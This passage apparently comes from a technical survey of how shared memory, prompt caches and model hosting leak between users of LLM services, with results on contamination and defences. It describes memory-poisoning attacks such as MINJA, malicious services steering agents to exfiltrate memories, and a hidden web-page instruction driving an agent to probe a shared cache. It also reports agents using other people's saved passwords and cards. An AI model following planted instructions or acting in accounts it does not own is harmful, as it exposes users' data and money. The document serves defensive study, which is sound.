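FIDES tracks data that the assistant copies or processes, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions. If the assistant books an isolation room only when a patient's test is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent such inferences, because doing so would rule out nearly every visible action after the assistant reads something confidential. They also run the checks just before tool calls and treat the reply to the user as harmless. This would be unsafe in a product where displaying a reply can send a request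 to an outside server, unless the operator applies the same checks to replies. An assistant with long-term memory would have to save the label with every note, or the restrictions would disappear when the conversation ended.

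## Agent memory shared by several users

An agent with long-term memory writes its own document store. After a task, it saves a note about what it did or learned, and when a later request resembles the earlier one, it retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt. For example, if one nurse has explained that the hospital's dosing table uses micrograms, the agent doesn't have to ask the next nurse.

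In symbols, suppose user u sends request x, and the agent gives answer y and takes actions a. It then updates its memory S:

Sₜ₊₁ = W(Sₜ, u, x, y, a).

When a different user u′ later sends request x′, the agent reads R(Sₜ₊₁, u′, x′), the part of the memory that looks relevant, and uses both it and the request to respond.

Agent memory changes whenever anyone uses the agent, whereas an ordinary document store changes when somebody adds or edits a file. Users often do not know that a remark has been saved as a note, and usually nobody checks whether the note applies to other people. The model may also imitate a retrieved note as a worked example, so the note can affect how the agent works as well as the information it has.

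### Contamination without an attacker

Suppose a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. Another user then asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies the first user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, use the term semantic contamination for cases where the agent inherits another user's meaning for a word. In transformation contamination, it inherits a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers. In procedural contamination, it inherits a method. For example, it counts each patient once when the new question asks for the total number of occurrences.

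The researchers tested two kinds of shared memory, both with GPT-4o. EHRAgent, which writes code to query medical databases, keeps a bank of records, each with a question, some background knowledge and the code that answered it. MURMUR, which they tested on tasks in a Slack workspace, shows the model the whole history of everyone's conversations. They wrote harmless conventions, paired each with up to three later tasks that the convention could spoil, and ran every pair three times. They used only tasks that the agent got right without the convention.

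| Shared memory | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record bank, MIMIC-III hospital data | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Record bank, eICU intensive-care data | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Conversation history, Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

These figures suggest that once a relevant note is in the memory, the agent will apply it to the wrong person more often than not. They are not estimates of how often contamination happens in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks related to each convention. The low figure for transformation on Slack is probably due to the tasks, since formatting preferences rarely make a chat message wrong.

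To reduce contamination, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent saved it. The rewriter kept facts and useful steps, removed personal definitions, preferences and procedures, and saved nothing if it could not separate the two. This lowered contamination from 57 to 6 per cent on Slack, but only from 71 to 33 per cent on eICU. EHRAgent's records contain code, and finding every line of code that rounds is harder than deleting a sentence about rounding.

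### Poisoning the memory with ordinary questions

A user can also contaminate the memory on purpose. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user with no direct access to the memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent to produce and save faulty reasoning. When a victim later asks something similar, the agent retrieves and follows that reasoning. In one version, a question about one patient makes the agent fetch another patient's records.

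The attack requires a memory that several users share, an agent that saves its own reasoning without review, and a victim whose question is close enough to retrieve the planted note. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports that it succeeded about 76 to 99 per cent of the time under these conditions. Sharma's own version of a query-only attack, on an agent answering questions about company policy, succeeded in 65.3 per cent of trials. The agent retrieved the planted note every time, but in three of the 15 scenarios it didn't adopt the false claim, apparently because the claim was implausible.

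A poisoned note is easy to delete once someone finds it, but by then the agent may have saved other notes that rely on it.

### Usefulness, access and forgetting in one test

An agent with shared memory has to keep secrets as well as guard against bad notes, and it can easily keep secrets by refusing to answer. *GATEMEM* (2026) therefore measures usefulness and secrecy together, along with whether the agent forgets what users ask it to delete. Its benchmark contains 91 invented message histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. Each history averages 223 messages from about 13 people, who add facts, correct them, change permissions and request deletions. The agent is asked 2,218 questions in total at different points in the histories. It is told who is asking and what the access rules are, but not which ability the question tests.

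Usefulness, U, is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers completely. The access violation rate, A, is the share of forbidden questions for which it leaks protected information or fails to refuse or redact. The forgetting failure rate, F, is the share of questions about deleted information for which it reveals, confirms or reconstructs the information, or doesn't reply that it has no such memory. The overall score is

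U × (1 − A) × (1 − F).

For example, GPT-5.4 with the whole office history in its prompt answered 89.6 per cent of legitimate questions, but had a violation rate of 33.9 per cent and a forgetting failure rate of 4.5 per cent. Its score was 0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955, or about 56.5 per cent. An agent scores zero if it refuses everything or leaks everything.

The next table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on the medical histories, except for the last two columns, which come from a separate measurement with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A-Mem, Mem0 and ReMeM are dedicated memory systems.

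| Method | U | A | F | Score | Average score, four domains (calculated) | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% | 65% | 4,040 | 4 |
| Retrieval, no access rules | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% | 37% | 1,550 | 12 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 34% | 1,150 | 11 |
| A-Mem | 65.7% | 24.0% | 6.8% | 46.6% | 37% | 1,370 | 42 |
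| Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8% | 24% | 1,270 | 86 |
| ReMeM (one of two versions) | 56.7% | 28.6% | 9.0% | 36.8% | 27% | 1,060 | 123 |

No method did well on all three measures. Putting the whole history in the prompt gave the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, yet a violation rate of 10 per cent would be unacceptable in a hospital. Adding access rules to retrieval cut violations, but the agent then missed or refused many legitimate questions. Results also depended heavily on the model. Given the whole office history, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was nearly as useful as GPT-5.4, but its violation rate was 69.0 per cent.

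The whole-history method may not work as well in real organisations. At about 24 tokens per message, a history is only about 5,200 tokens long, and a busy hospital would produce that much in minutes.

On the medical histories, indirect questions often caused the violations. When one relative asked whether a patient's record was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, A-Mem marked its reply as redacted and then confirmed the infection. Deleted facts similarly reappeared in replies when someone asked a yes-or-no question about them. The benchmark tests only whether the agent mentions deleted information, so a good score doesn't prove that the text was deleted from the database.

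### Separate stores and owner labels

Every method that *GATEMEM* tested left the final decision about what to reveal to the language model. Keeping forbidden notes away from the model is safer. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mudgal and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with invented users, and that each stopped the agent from passing on another user's notes.

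The operator can give each user a separate store, but this relies on the login system to identify the user correctly and prevents colleagues from benefiting from each other's notes. Alternatively, users can share a store in which every note has an owner label that the software checks during retrieval. This reduces duplication when several users may read the same note, but every search must apply the filter, as with a shared vector index. The software can also check the labels in the assembled prompt just before the model reads it. This catches notes that arrived by a route without a filter, but if it removes four of the five retrieved notes, the model has only one to work with. With either check, a summary of several people's notes must keep all their labels, as in FIDES.

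*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when these controls are missing. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put all 763 of the users' past logins in one memory. The top five notes retrieved included another user's password for 84.7 per cent of the apps a task needed. Only separate stores reduced this exposure to zero.

Agents rarely used these passwords. One model, DeepSeek, acted in another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs. The danger was much greater when the user's own password was missing and the memory presented a single password belonging to someone else as the user's. Seven models then used that password in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in up to 15. The usual test of whether an agent completed its task can miss this. In one run that passed, the agent bought the requested earbuds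 with a stranger's saved card.

Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 runs when the researchers added only the owner's name to the note, changing "Earlier session" to "Earlier session for" followed by the name. The position or phrasing of the name seems to matter, because a tag at the end of the line reduced misuse from 28 runs to none with Grok but only from 31 to 28 with Claude Sonnet. An instruction to use only the requester's own passwords was also less effective than a name in the note.

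With owners named in the notes, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory held only the user's own passwords. The names must also be correct. When the notes wrongly named the requester as owner, two models used another user's password in 30 and 32 of 35 runs in one format. The agent should therefore take the owner's name from the login session when it writes the note. Inferring the owner later is unreliable, since a language model identified the owner of 69 per cent of unnamed notes, and of none where the username was a phone number. So and colleagues recommend names as a second layer behind access control, because text in a prompt can't enforce anything.

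### Authority tied to the source

An owner label records whose note it is, but not what the note may be used for. If the agent reads on a web page that the hospital has approved a drug, it can truthfully report that the page contains this claim. Saving the claim and later treating it as hospital policy is dangerous.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give each claim in memory a kind and an authority, both on the same five-step scale: description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. The kind κ depends on what the claim states, and the authority α on where it came from. A user's own words can carry any authority up to permission, whereas an outside document can supply only descriptions. The claim c then counts as

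λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)),

so the "approved" drug is only a description, however official the page sounds. When someone makes a request, a model decides which kind of claim the answer needs, and the system retrieves only claims that reach that level. For anything above a description, the claim must also come from a source with authority over the person the request concerns. One user can't set another user's preferences.

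The tests used EHRAgent with GPT-4o-mini under the MINJA attack. The last column shows how many notes each defence removed from those retrieved for harmless questions.

| Defence | Attacks carried out | Notes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0% |
| Consensus among notes (A-MemGuard) | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Refusing whole notes because of their origin (TMA-NM) | 0% | 70.4% |
| Separate store for each user | 0% | 71.4% |
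| SAFE-Mem | 0% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem, ignoring whom a note has authority over | 44.4% | 2.0% |

SAFE-Mem seems to offer the safety of separate stores with almost no drawbacks, but an attacker could still make the agent useless for certain questions. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4 per cent of the victim's questions. A final check blocked the code because the patient number came from another user's note, which protected the victim from a wrong record but presumably left them without the right one.

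SAFE-Mem also depends on trustworthy records of how each input arrived, and on a model that correctly judges what a request needs. If a user is talked into asking the agent to remember a false claim, the claim gets that user's authority. SAFE-Mem protects the memory's integrity but not its confidentiality. Any user's request for a description can retrieve any note, so an operator who keeps secrets in the memory would still have to control who can read them.

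### Signatures and votes

Sharma's defence, SMSR, has a mathematical guarantee. A server uses a secret key to sign every note that enters through the normal route, and the agent ignores notes without a valid signature. This stopped every attack by someone who could write directly to the database but did not have the key. It does nothing against MINJA, because the notes the agent writes for the attacker also get valid signatures.

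For those attacks SMSR uses a vote, much like the vote among models trained on separate data. It retrieves the 20 most relevant notes, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict wins. If t of m retrieved notes are poisoned, a draw of k notes avoids them all with probability

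p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C counts the possible selections. With one poisoned note among 20, p is 0.75. The attacker needs a poisoned note in at least three of the five draws, which happens with probability 10.4 per cent. In 450 trials, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Against the query-only attack, success fell from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent.

The guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned notes are added. The limit rises to 40 per cent with two and 68 per cent with three, so the operator has to restrict how many notes each person can add and stop people from opening extra accounts. Every question takes ten model calls instead of one. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90 to 85 per cent. Replacing the secret key invalidates all earlier notes.

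The judge is another weak point. The vote needs it because counting identical answers favours the attacker, whose false claim is worded the same way each time, while honest answers vary in wording. But a judge given only the question and the answer may be unable to determine whether the expense limit is $5,000 or $50,000. In Sharma's tests, A-MemGuard let through fewer attacks (3.8 per cent), but it offers no guarantee. It did much worse in tests by Li and colleagues, where five paraphrased copies of a false claim could become the consensus.

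### Leaks from a private store

Separate stores prevent one user from retrieving another's notes, but an agent can still send a user's notes to outside services. When it books a medical appointment through such a service, for example, it may include a health condition that it remembers. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious service can exploit this with replies that steer the agent into retrieving more of the user's memory and passing it on in later requests. The effect can persist after the first use because the agent stores those replies.

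In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80.0 per cent of the records when users triggered it without limit, and 47.0 per cent after 20 triggers. The attacker needs the victim's agent to use the malicious service at least once, but doesn't need to break the separation between users. As with EchoLeak, the agent retrieves only what its user may read, so the operator also has to control what leaves the agent, for example with information-flow labels.

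Agents can also communicate through shared components other than memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes tests in which researchers switched off the memory and some agents with harmful goals still passed those goals to later agents through shared files.

### What colleagues lose

In the EHRAgent test, 71.4 per cent of the notes that helped with harmless questions would have disappeared if every user had a separate store. In a hospital, each nurse would have to teach the agent about the micrograms again, and the agent would repeat mistakes with one physician that another had already corrected. A password filter had a similar effect in the study by So and colleagues. It stopped the misuse but left the memory empty for at least 44 of 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people. This is the right result for passwords, since no one should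 benefit from a colleague's login.

The hospital could separate notes by content, keeping passwords, patient details and personal preferences in each user's own store and facts about the databases in one shared by the whole ward. A person or a program would have to decide which notes are general enough to share. The rewriting step that Yang and colleagues tested could do this for conversations, but a third of the eICU runs were still contaminated afterwards, so a person should probably review any note that contains code.

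## The prompt cache shared by a language model service's customers

A prompt cache leaks information through timing. Customers get essentially the same answers as they would without it, only sooner. An agent with shared memory can leak because it puts one user's words into another user's prompt, which a prompt cache doesn't do.

### What the cache stores

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. During prefill, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to determine how much to take from each of their values. For token t, the result is

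oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the sum covers only token t and the tokens before it. Later tokens have no effect, so the keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens of a prompt are the same whatever comes next. The server can keep them and reuse them for any other prompt that begins with the same 1,000 tokens.

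The match has to start at the first token. If one prompt begins with a physician's name and another with a nurse's name, the server can't reuse anything, even if the same ten pages of guidelines follow, because the results for those pages depend on the name before them.

To find matches quickly, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It computes a hash for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash:

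h₀ = H(tokens₀), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokensⱼ).

Each hash therefore identifies the block and everything before it. The server looks up the hashes in order and stops at the first one that isn't in the cache. If two prompts first differ at their 1,000th token, they share 62 full blocks, so the server reuses results for 992 tokens and computes the rest.

In a test in *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), the cache cut the wait for the first token of the answer from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts that began with the same 2,119 tokens.

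### What an early answer reveals

Suppose a hospital and a newspaper use the same language model service, which has one cache for all its customers. A reporter with only an ordinary account guesses the opening of a prompt about a politician's treatment, sends it, and times the response. If the answer begins unusually early, someone has probably sent that text before.

The timing difference can be hard to detect. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that it grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster processors, and waiting times on busy servers can hide it. The attacker also gets only one clean measurement per guess, because the guess itself puts the text in the cache. Providers keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours.

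Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, measure the leak as an advantage, ε. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the text is in the cache. An attacker who sees one response time can then guess correctly with probability at most

(1 + ε)/2.

The attacker's advantage ranges from 0, when they do no better than chance, to 1, when they can always guess correctly. On busy test servers with an unprotected cache, the advantage was 0.17 to 0.22 for a text of 7,168 tokens. At 0.22, the attacker guesses correctly at most 61 per cent of the time.

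Less busy servers leak more. In another paper, *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested a server at a quarter and at half of its capacity. They measured an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97 for a text of 4,096 tokens, enough to guess correctly at least 89 per cent of the time.

An attacker can also try to reconstruct a prompt piece by piece, keeping the guesses that are answered sooner. With blocks of 16 tokens, this is hopeless for free text, because the attacker would have to guess all 16 tokens at once. Addagada puts the number of possibilities at about 10⁸³. But many business prompts are forms in which only a name or an account number changes, so the attacker has far fewer possibilities to try. The attacker can sometimes check a suspected value with just one request.

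### The audit and the move to accounts

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* described this timing channel in 2024. Its black-box study of online services reported that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, among others, shared caches to cut costs. Gu, Li and colleagues then audited 17 commercial services by comparing response times for repeated and new prompts, and published the results in 2025. According to *Isonomy*, they found caches shared between users on 7 of the 17.

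The audit showed that the channel existed, but not that anyone had used it to steal a prompt. The other ten services may have had no shared cache, or the timing difference may have been too small to detect.

Providers then restricted sharing to an account or a part of one. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI now shares a cache within an organisation, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI within a subscription, Google's Vertex AI within a project, and Anthropic within a workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. Anthropic previously shared a cache across the whole organisation. vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default, but its developers added an optional way to separate users after someone registered the leak as a security vulnerability in 2025.

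### Adding a salt to the hash

vLLM's option is a salt, an extra value that goes into the first hash:

h₀ = H(σ, tokens₀),

where σ is the salt. If each account has its own salt, the hospital and the newspaper get different hashes for identical text. Every later hash depends on the first, so none of the hospital's blocks can match a request from the newspaper. The salt should be hard to guess, and Addagada proposes computing it from the customer's identity and a secret that only the server knows. This takes one short computation per request.

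A salt protects better than a delay or a filter because it prevents the cache hit instead of hiding it. But it doesn't protect against leaks through leftover accelerator memory or shared batches. It also doesn't work for semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them for similar questions. These caches compare meanings instead of hashes, so the operator has to give each customer a separate index.

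The drawback is that the server must compute and store common text again for every customer. Addagada suggests leaving the common opening unsalted and adding the salt at the first block where prompts differ. Calculations from the measured response times, not tests of a working system, suggest this would keep 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, and 63 per cent with 1,500 shared tokens. Someone would also have to decide where the private text begins, and anyone could still find out that a customer uses a particular template.

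### Why the price depends on the workload

Giving each customer a different salt prevents reuse between customers but not within one customer's requests, so the amount of reuse lost depends on how often customers repeat each other's text rather than their own. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of reuse in three public datasets in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*.

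| Dataset | Reuse within a user's requests | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Giving each user a separate cache works well for long conversations, because each new request repeats the conversation so far. But when thousands of people send short questions to an application with the same long instructions, nearly all the reuse is between users, and separate caches prevent it. The slowdown can also be greater with larger models. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2 to 9 per cent with a model of 13 billion parameters, and by 8 to 39 per cent with one of 70 billion.

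Sun and Xiao compared separation by account with full sharing on two sets of requests. The first was mostly continuing conversations, and the second had more documents that several accounts used. They measured throughput, the amount of work the servers complete when fully loaded. Throughput should be roughly inversely proportional to the share of prompt tokens that the servers still have to compute.

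| | Mostly conversations | More shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cache, full sharing | 61.8% | 56.8% |
| Tokens from the cache, separation by account | 59.7% | 46.1% |
| Throughput predicted from these shares (calculated) | 0.382/0.403 = 0.95 | 0.432/0.539 = 0.80 |
| Throughput measured, relative to full sharing | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The prediction matches the measurement, so a provider that knows how much its customers' prompts overlap can estimate the overhead of separating their caches before doing so. For a service used mostly for conversations, an overhead of 5 per cent is small.

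### Sharing text that looks harmless: SafeKV

Two systems try to recover the reuse between customers by sharing only some blocks. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, chooses which blocks to share based on their content. Every new block starts out private to the user who sent it. In the background, SafeKV uses fixed rules to check for things like email addresses and identity numbers, and a small language model to check for private information that the rules miss. If the small model's result is uncertain, the large model that serves the customers checks the block, using the earlier conversation as context. SafeKV shares a block only after it passes, and makes it private again if the pattern of cache hits looks like probing.

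Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of full isolation, with up to 40.6 per cent less added delay. In their attack tests, it protected sensitive prompts more than 94 per cent of the time on average.

Nobody else can reuse a block until the checks on it finish. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description and found that the small model took about two seconds per check. On a single processor, the small model also competed with the main model, and SafeKV sometimes found fewer matches than complete separation did. SafeKV did much better when the checks ran on a separate processor, so its performance depends partly on whether the service can pay for one.

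A more basic problem is that harmless text can still reveal something private. A public leaflet about HIV treatment contains nobody's personal data, but if a hospital's assistant has just copied it into a prompt, someone has probably asked about HIV. In an experiment by Sun and Xiao, a victim questioned an assistant that retrieved passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim asked had to pick which of four candidate passages the assistant had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 per cent of the time on an otherwise idle server and 85 per cent at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A filter that looks for private details would not have marked those passages as private.

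### Sharing until somebody else reuses the text: CacheSolidarity

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, restricts sharing based on who reuses cached blocks, not on what the blocks contain. Each block has an owner, the user who first sent it, and a flag that is initially off. When another user's request matches a series of blocks, the server reuses them and flags the last one that matched. From then on, the server reuses each block after the flagged one only for that block's owner.

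For example, Ann sends a standard referral letter with her patient's name at the end. Ben sends the same letter with a different name. The server reuses the standard part for Ben and flags the block where that part ends. If Cy then sends the letter with Ann's patient's name, the server stops reusing the cache at the flagged block, so his answer arrives no sooner than it would with a wrong name.

CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70 per cent more cache reuse and 30 per cent lower delay than giving each user a separate cache. On average it came within 5 to 10 per cent of full sharing. However, commercial services separate caches by account, and an account may have thousands of users who already share a cache, so the gain over what providers do now would usually be smaller. The comparison also included a workload in which no user repeated their own text, so separate caches had no hits.

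CacheSolidarity gives a weaker guarantee than a salt in two cases. It doesn't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also doesn't protect text that nobody else has reused yet. If Cy sends his letter before Ben does and guesses the name correctly, he gets a full match. Pennas and colleagues estimated from four datasets that an attacker would guess correctly on the first try for 3.2 per cent of prompts with secrets. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to make the guesses. An attacker with a better model or a short list of likely patients could guess correctly more often.

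Sun and Xiao attacked CacheSolidarity and detected the first cache hit from another account with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information, because where a victim's request leaves a flag affects how much of a later request matches. In *Isonomy*, the same researchers tested a case in which other accounts had already shared the standard text. There, the attacker identified the victim's prompt among eight candidates in 12.8 per cent of trials, about the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. CacheSolidarity therefore protects popular templates well, but lets an attacker reliably test one guess about any new text. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation where security must be absolute.

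### Isonomy: every hit looks like a miss

Isonomy keeps one cache for all customers but hides cache hits between sharing groups. A request's group contains only that request unless the customer names a larger one. A request may receive its first token sooner if it matches text that its own group has cached. If it matches text from outside the group, the server uses the stored results but releases the first token when it would have if that match had been a miss. Sun and Xiao call the hypothetical request without the match its "miss twin".

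A large service runs many copies of a model, which makes the twin harder to work out. The router prefers to send a request to the copy that already holds its opening text, so a hit can also change the request's queue. Isonomy works out where the twin would have gone by using only the matches that the request's group is allowed to see. When Sun and Xiao tried hiding hits without this step, an attacker could detect the hits as a second server came back into use, and the upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.43. With the step, the bound was 0.07, which was within measurement noise.

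The prediction mode estimates when the twin's first token would have been ready. It works out from the queue which processing steps the twin would have needed and predicts how long each would take. It then picks a random release time V, called a gate, shortly after the estimate. If the real token is ready at time Y, the customer gets it at

Z = max(Y, V).

Suppose the twin would have been ready at about 900 milliseconds and the gate is at 930. A hit ready at 300 milliseconds and a miss ready at 880 both wait until 930, while a miss ready at 960 leaves immediately. Only unusually slow misses stand out, and the system sets the range of gates so that these misses give an attacker an advantage of at most 0.01 if its predictions are right.

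The execution mode reserves the places in the processing steps that the twin's extra work would have taken, and fills them with work from other customers' waiting prompts. If no suitable prompt is waiting, it processes meaningless tokens instead. The hit's first token is then ready at the end of the same step as its twin's would have been, so the mode doesn't need a predicted duration to decide when to release it.

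In tests on two, four and eight servers, the upper bounds on an attacker's advantage were between 0.015 and 0.051 for the two modes, all within measurement noise. An attacker with an advantage of 0.051 guesses correctly less than 53 per cent of the time. The modes differed far more in throughput than in these bounds.

| Method | What it separates | Throughput, mostly conversations | Throughput, more shared documents |
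|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | every request | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt for each account | accounts | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Isonomy, execution mode | every request | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| New salt for each request (calculated) | every request | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The prediction mode does so well because holding back a finished token takes no processor time, as the server has already moved on to other work. In the execution mode, 18 per cent of the tokens that the servers processed on the conversation workload were meaningless. When Sun and Xiao made each conversation a sharing group, few cache hits were left to hide, so the execution mode improved greatly and matched full sharing.

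The prediction mode makes customers wait longer. On the conversation workload, it delayed hits by 340 milliseconds on average and misses by 19. When few requests were waiting, it added 0.35 to 0.46 seconds to the 90th-percentile delay. A voice assistant that has to respond within half a second would be better off with a salt. Isonomy also has to bill a hidden hit as a miss, because a discount for cached tokens would reveal the hit, so the provider keeps most of the benefit. The figure of 0.98 comes from two servers, and Sun and Xiao estimate about 0.85 for a cluster of 4,096 with much more overlap between prompts.

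### Savings that reach other customers

Hiding a cache hit from the customer who caused it may not be enough, because the requests waiting behind it still finish sooner. Most servers process prompts in steps, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. If the server can skip 1,024 tokens of one prompt, every request behind that prompt moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. In *Where the Savings Go*, 16 requests waiting behind such a hit each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

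An attacker can therefore send a guess with a few short requests around it and watch when the short ones finish. The short requests match nothing in the cache, so a defence that delays only cache hits doesn't affect them. On one server at up to half capacity, this attack gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

The attack works less well in other conditions. On nearly full servers, the victim's text often drops out of the cache before the attacker can test for it. With four servers taking requests in turn, a single guess at a text of 1,024 tokens had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11. False alarms are also a problem when the target is rare, as in searches for poisoned documents. If only one in 1,000 candidate texts is in the cache, the measured error rates guarantee only a 14 per cent chance that a positive result is right.

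Random delays are a poor defence. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the match and how the attacker arranged the requests. These average delays were 9 to 16 times the timing shift they were meant to hide.

They also proved that this is not just a weakness of particular defences. Suppose a system limits the advantage from any one text to ε. If k other accounts have sent some text, and a customer's benefit is measured on a scale of length R, then the customer can gain on average at most

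R·k·ε

from their having sent it. For example, if response times count only up to 10 seconds, ε is 0.01 and one other account sent the text, the customer can save at most 0.1 seconds on average. With ε at zero they save nothing, although the provider may still save energy. The proof assumes that customers stay within ordinary rate limits and that the content of the answers doesn't affect what the accounts send next.

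This seems to contradict Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao published in the same month. Isonomy hides cache hits only in a request's own timing, so Sun and Xiao limit it to services where customers can't detect the work that servers do for others. To see whether such services exist, they tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent prompts of at least 98,000 tokens and found no delay beyond measurement noise in their own short requests nearby.

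The result is encouraging, but its precision varies among the three providers. For groups of short requests, the upper bound on the advantage was 0.05 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.15 for Google. Sun and Xiao double these bounds to cover cache hits, so the advantage on Google's service could still be as high as 0.30, which corresponds to guessing correctly 65 per cent of the time. A provider could also change its scheduling without telling anyone. A provider that runs Isonomy would have to repeat the test after each change, but one that uses a salt would not.

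### Whether an account is the right boundary

Separation by account assumes that everyone using an account is allowed to know what the others send, which is reasonable for one person or a small team. This separation is easy to enforce because the provider already identifies the account for billing.

Sun and Xiao give three cases in which the assumption fails. Resellers send requests from many unrelated people through one account, so the provider sees a single customer. Someone who steals a key can spend the owner's money and test for text the owner has sent. The third case is agents, which send requests that nobody reviews. A web page with hidden instructions could make one agent test for text from other agents that use the same key and send the result to an attacker. An attacker who controls an agent can already read that agent's prompt, but the cache extends the attack to prompts the agent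 has never seen.

In their measurements, when the attacker used the victim's own account, separating the cache by account leaked about as much as no protection. The attacker picked the victim's prompt from eight candidates in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. With Isonomy's two modes, the attacker succeeded in 11.5 and 10.6 per cent of trials.

*Isonomy* recommends separating every request by default and letting customers choose what to share. *Where the Savings Go* instead recommends a salt for each group of users who trust one another, supplied by whoever knows the group. A reseller, for example, can tell its customers apart when the provider can't. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, already accepts isolation keys from customers, and vLLM accepts a salt with each request. However, this approach relies on resellers to supply the salts, and they have little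 reason to do so if shared text is cheaper.

Giving each conversation its own salt would probably be enough for the hospital. In the conversation workload, 89 per cent of the reusable tokens came from earlier in the same conversation, so by the same arithmetic as before, this would keep about 85 per cent of the throughput of full sharing. A porter could no longer use the cache to test whether a physician had asked about a particular patient, and other requests could not reveal cache hits between conversations because there would be none. Once per conversation, the hospital would pay the full price for its standard instructions instead of the discounted price for cached text.

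## Customers' models on shared machines: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

A salt keeps one customer from detecting another's prompts in the cache, but it doesn't help if a customer can take over the machine that holds the cache. Companies that host other people's models face this risk because an uploaded model may contain a program, which the company then runs on machines shared with other customers.

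### Model files that run code

A file that stores a model's weights may also contain code. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and an instruction can call any function on the computer. Loading a pickle file from a stranger may therefore run code that the stranger wrote.

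Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models, developed a safer format called Safetensors. It stores only numbers, with their names and dimensions, so loading a file should not run any code. But many people still use pickle, and Hugging Face chose not to ban it. Instead, it scans pickle files and puts warnings on the dangerous ones. According to the security firm Wiz, Hugging Face's servers would still run flagged models in 2024.

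Files without code can also be dangerous if the program that loads them has a flaw. *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (The Hacker News, May 2026) described such a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. If a model file listed more data than it contained, Ollama would read on into neighbouring memory, which might hold passwords or other users' conversations. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Version 0.17.1 fixed it.

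Some services accept whole programs from customers. Replicate's customers upload a model packaged with its software, and SAP AI Core runs its customers' training code. These providers have to assume that any customer can run code, so they rely on the barriers around that code.

### What Wiz found in 2024

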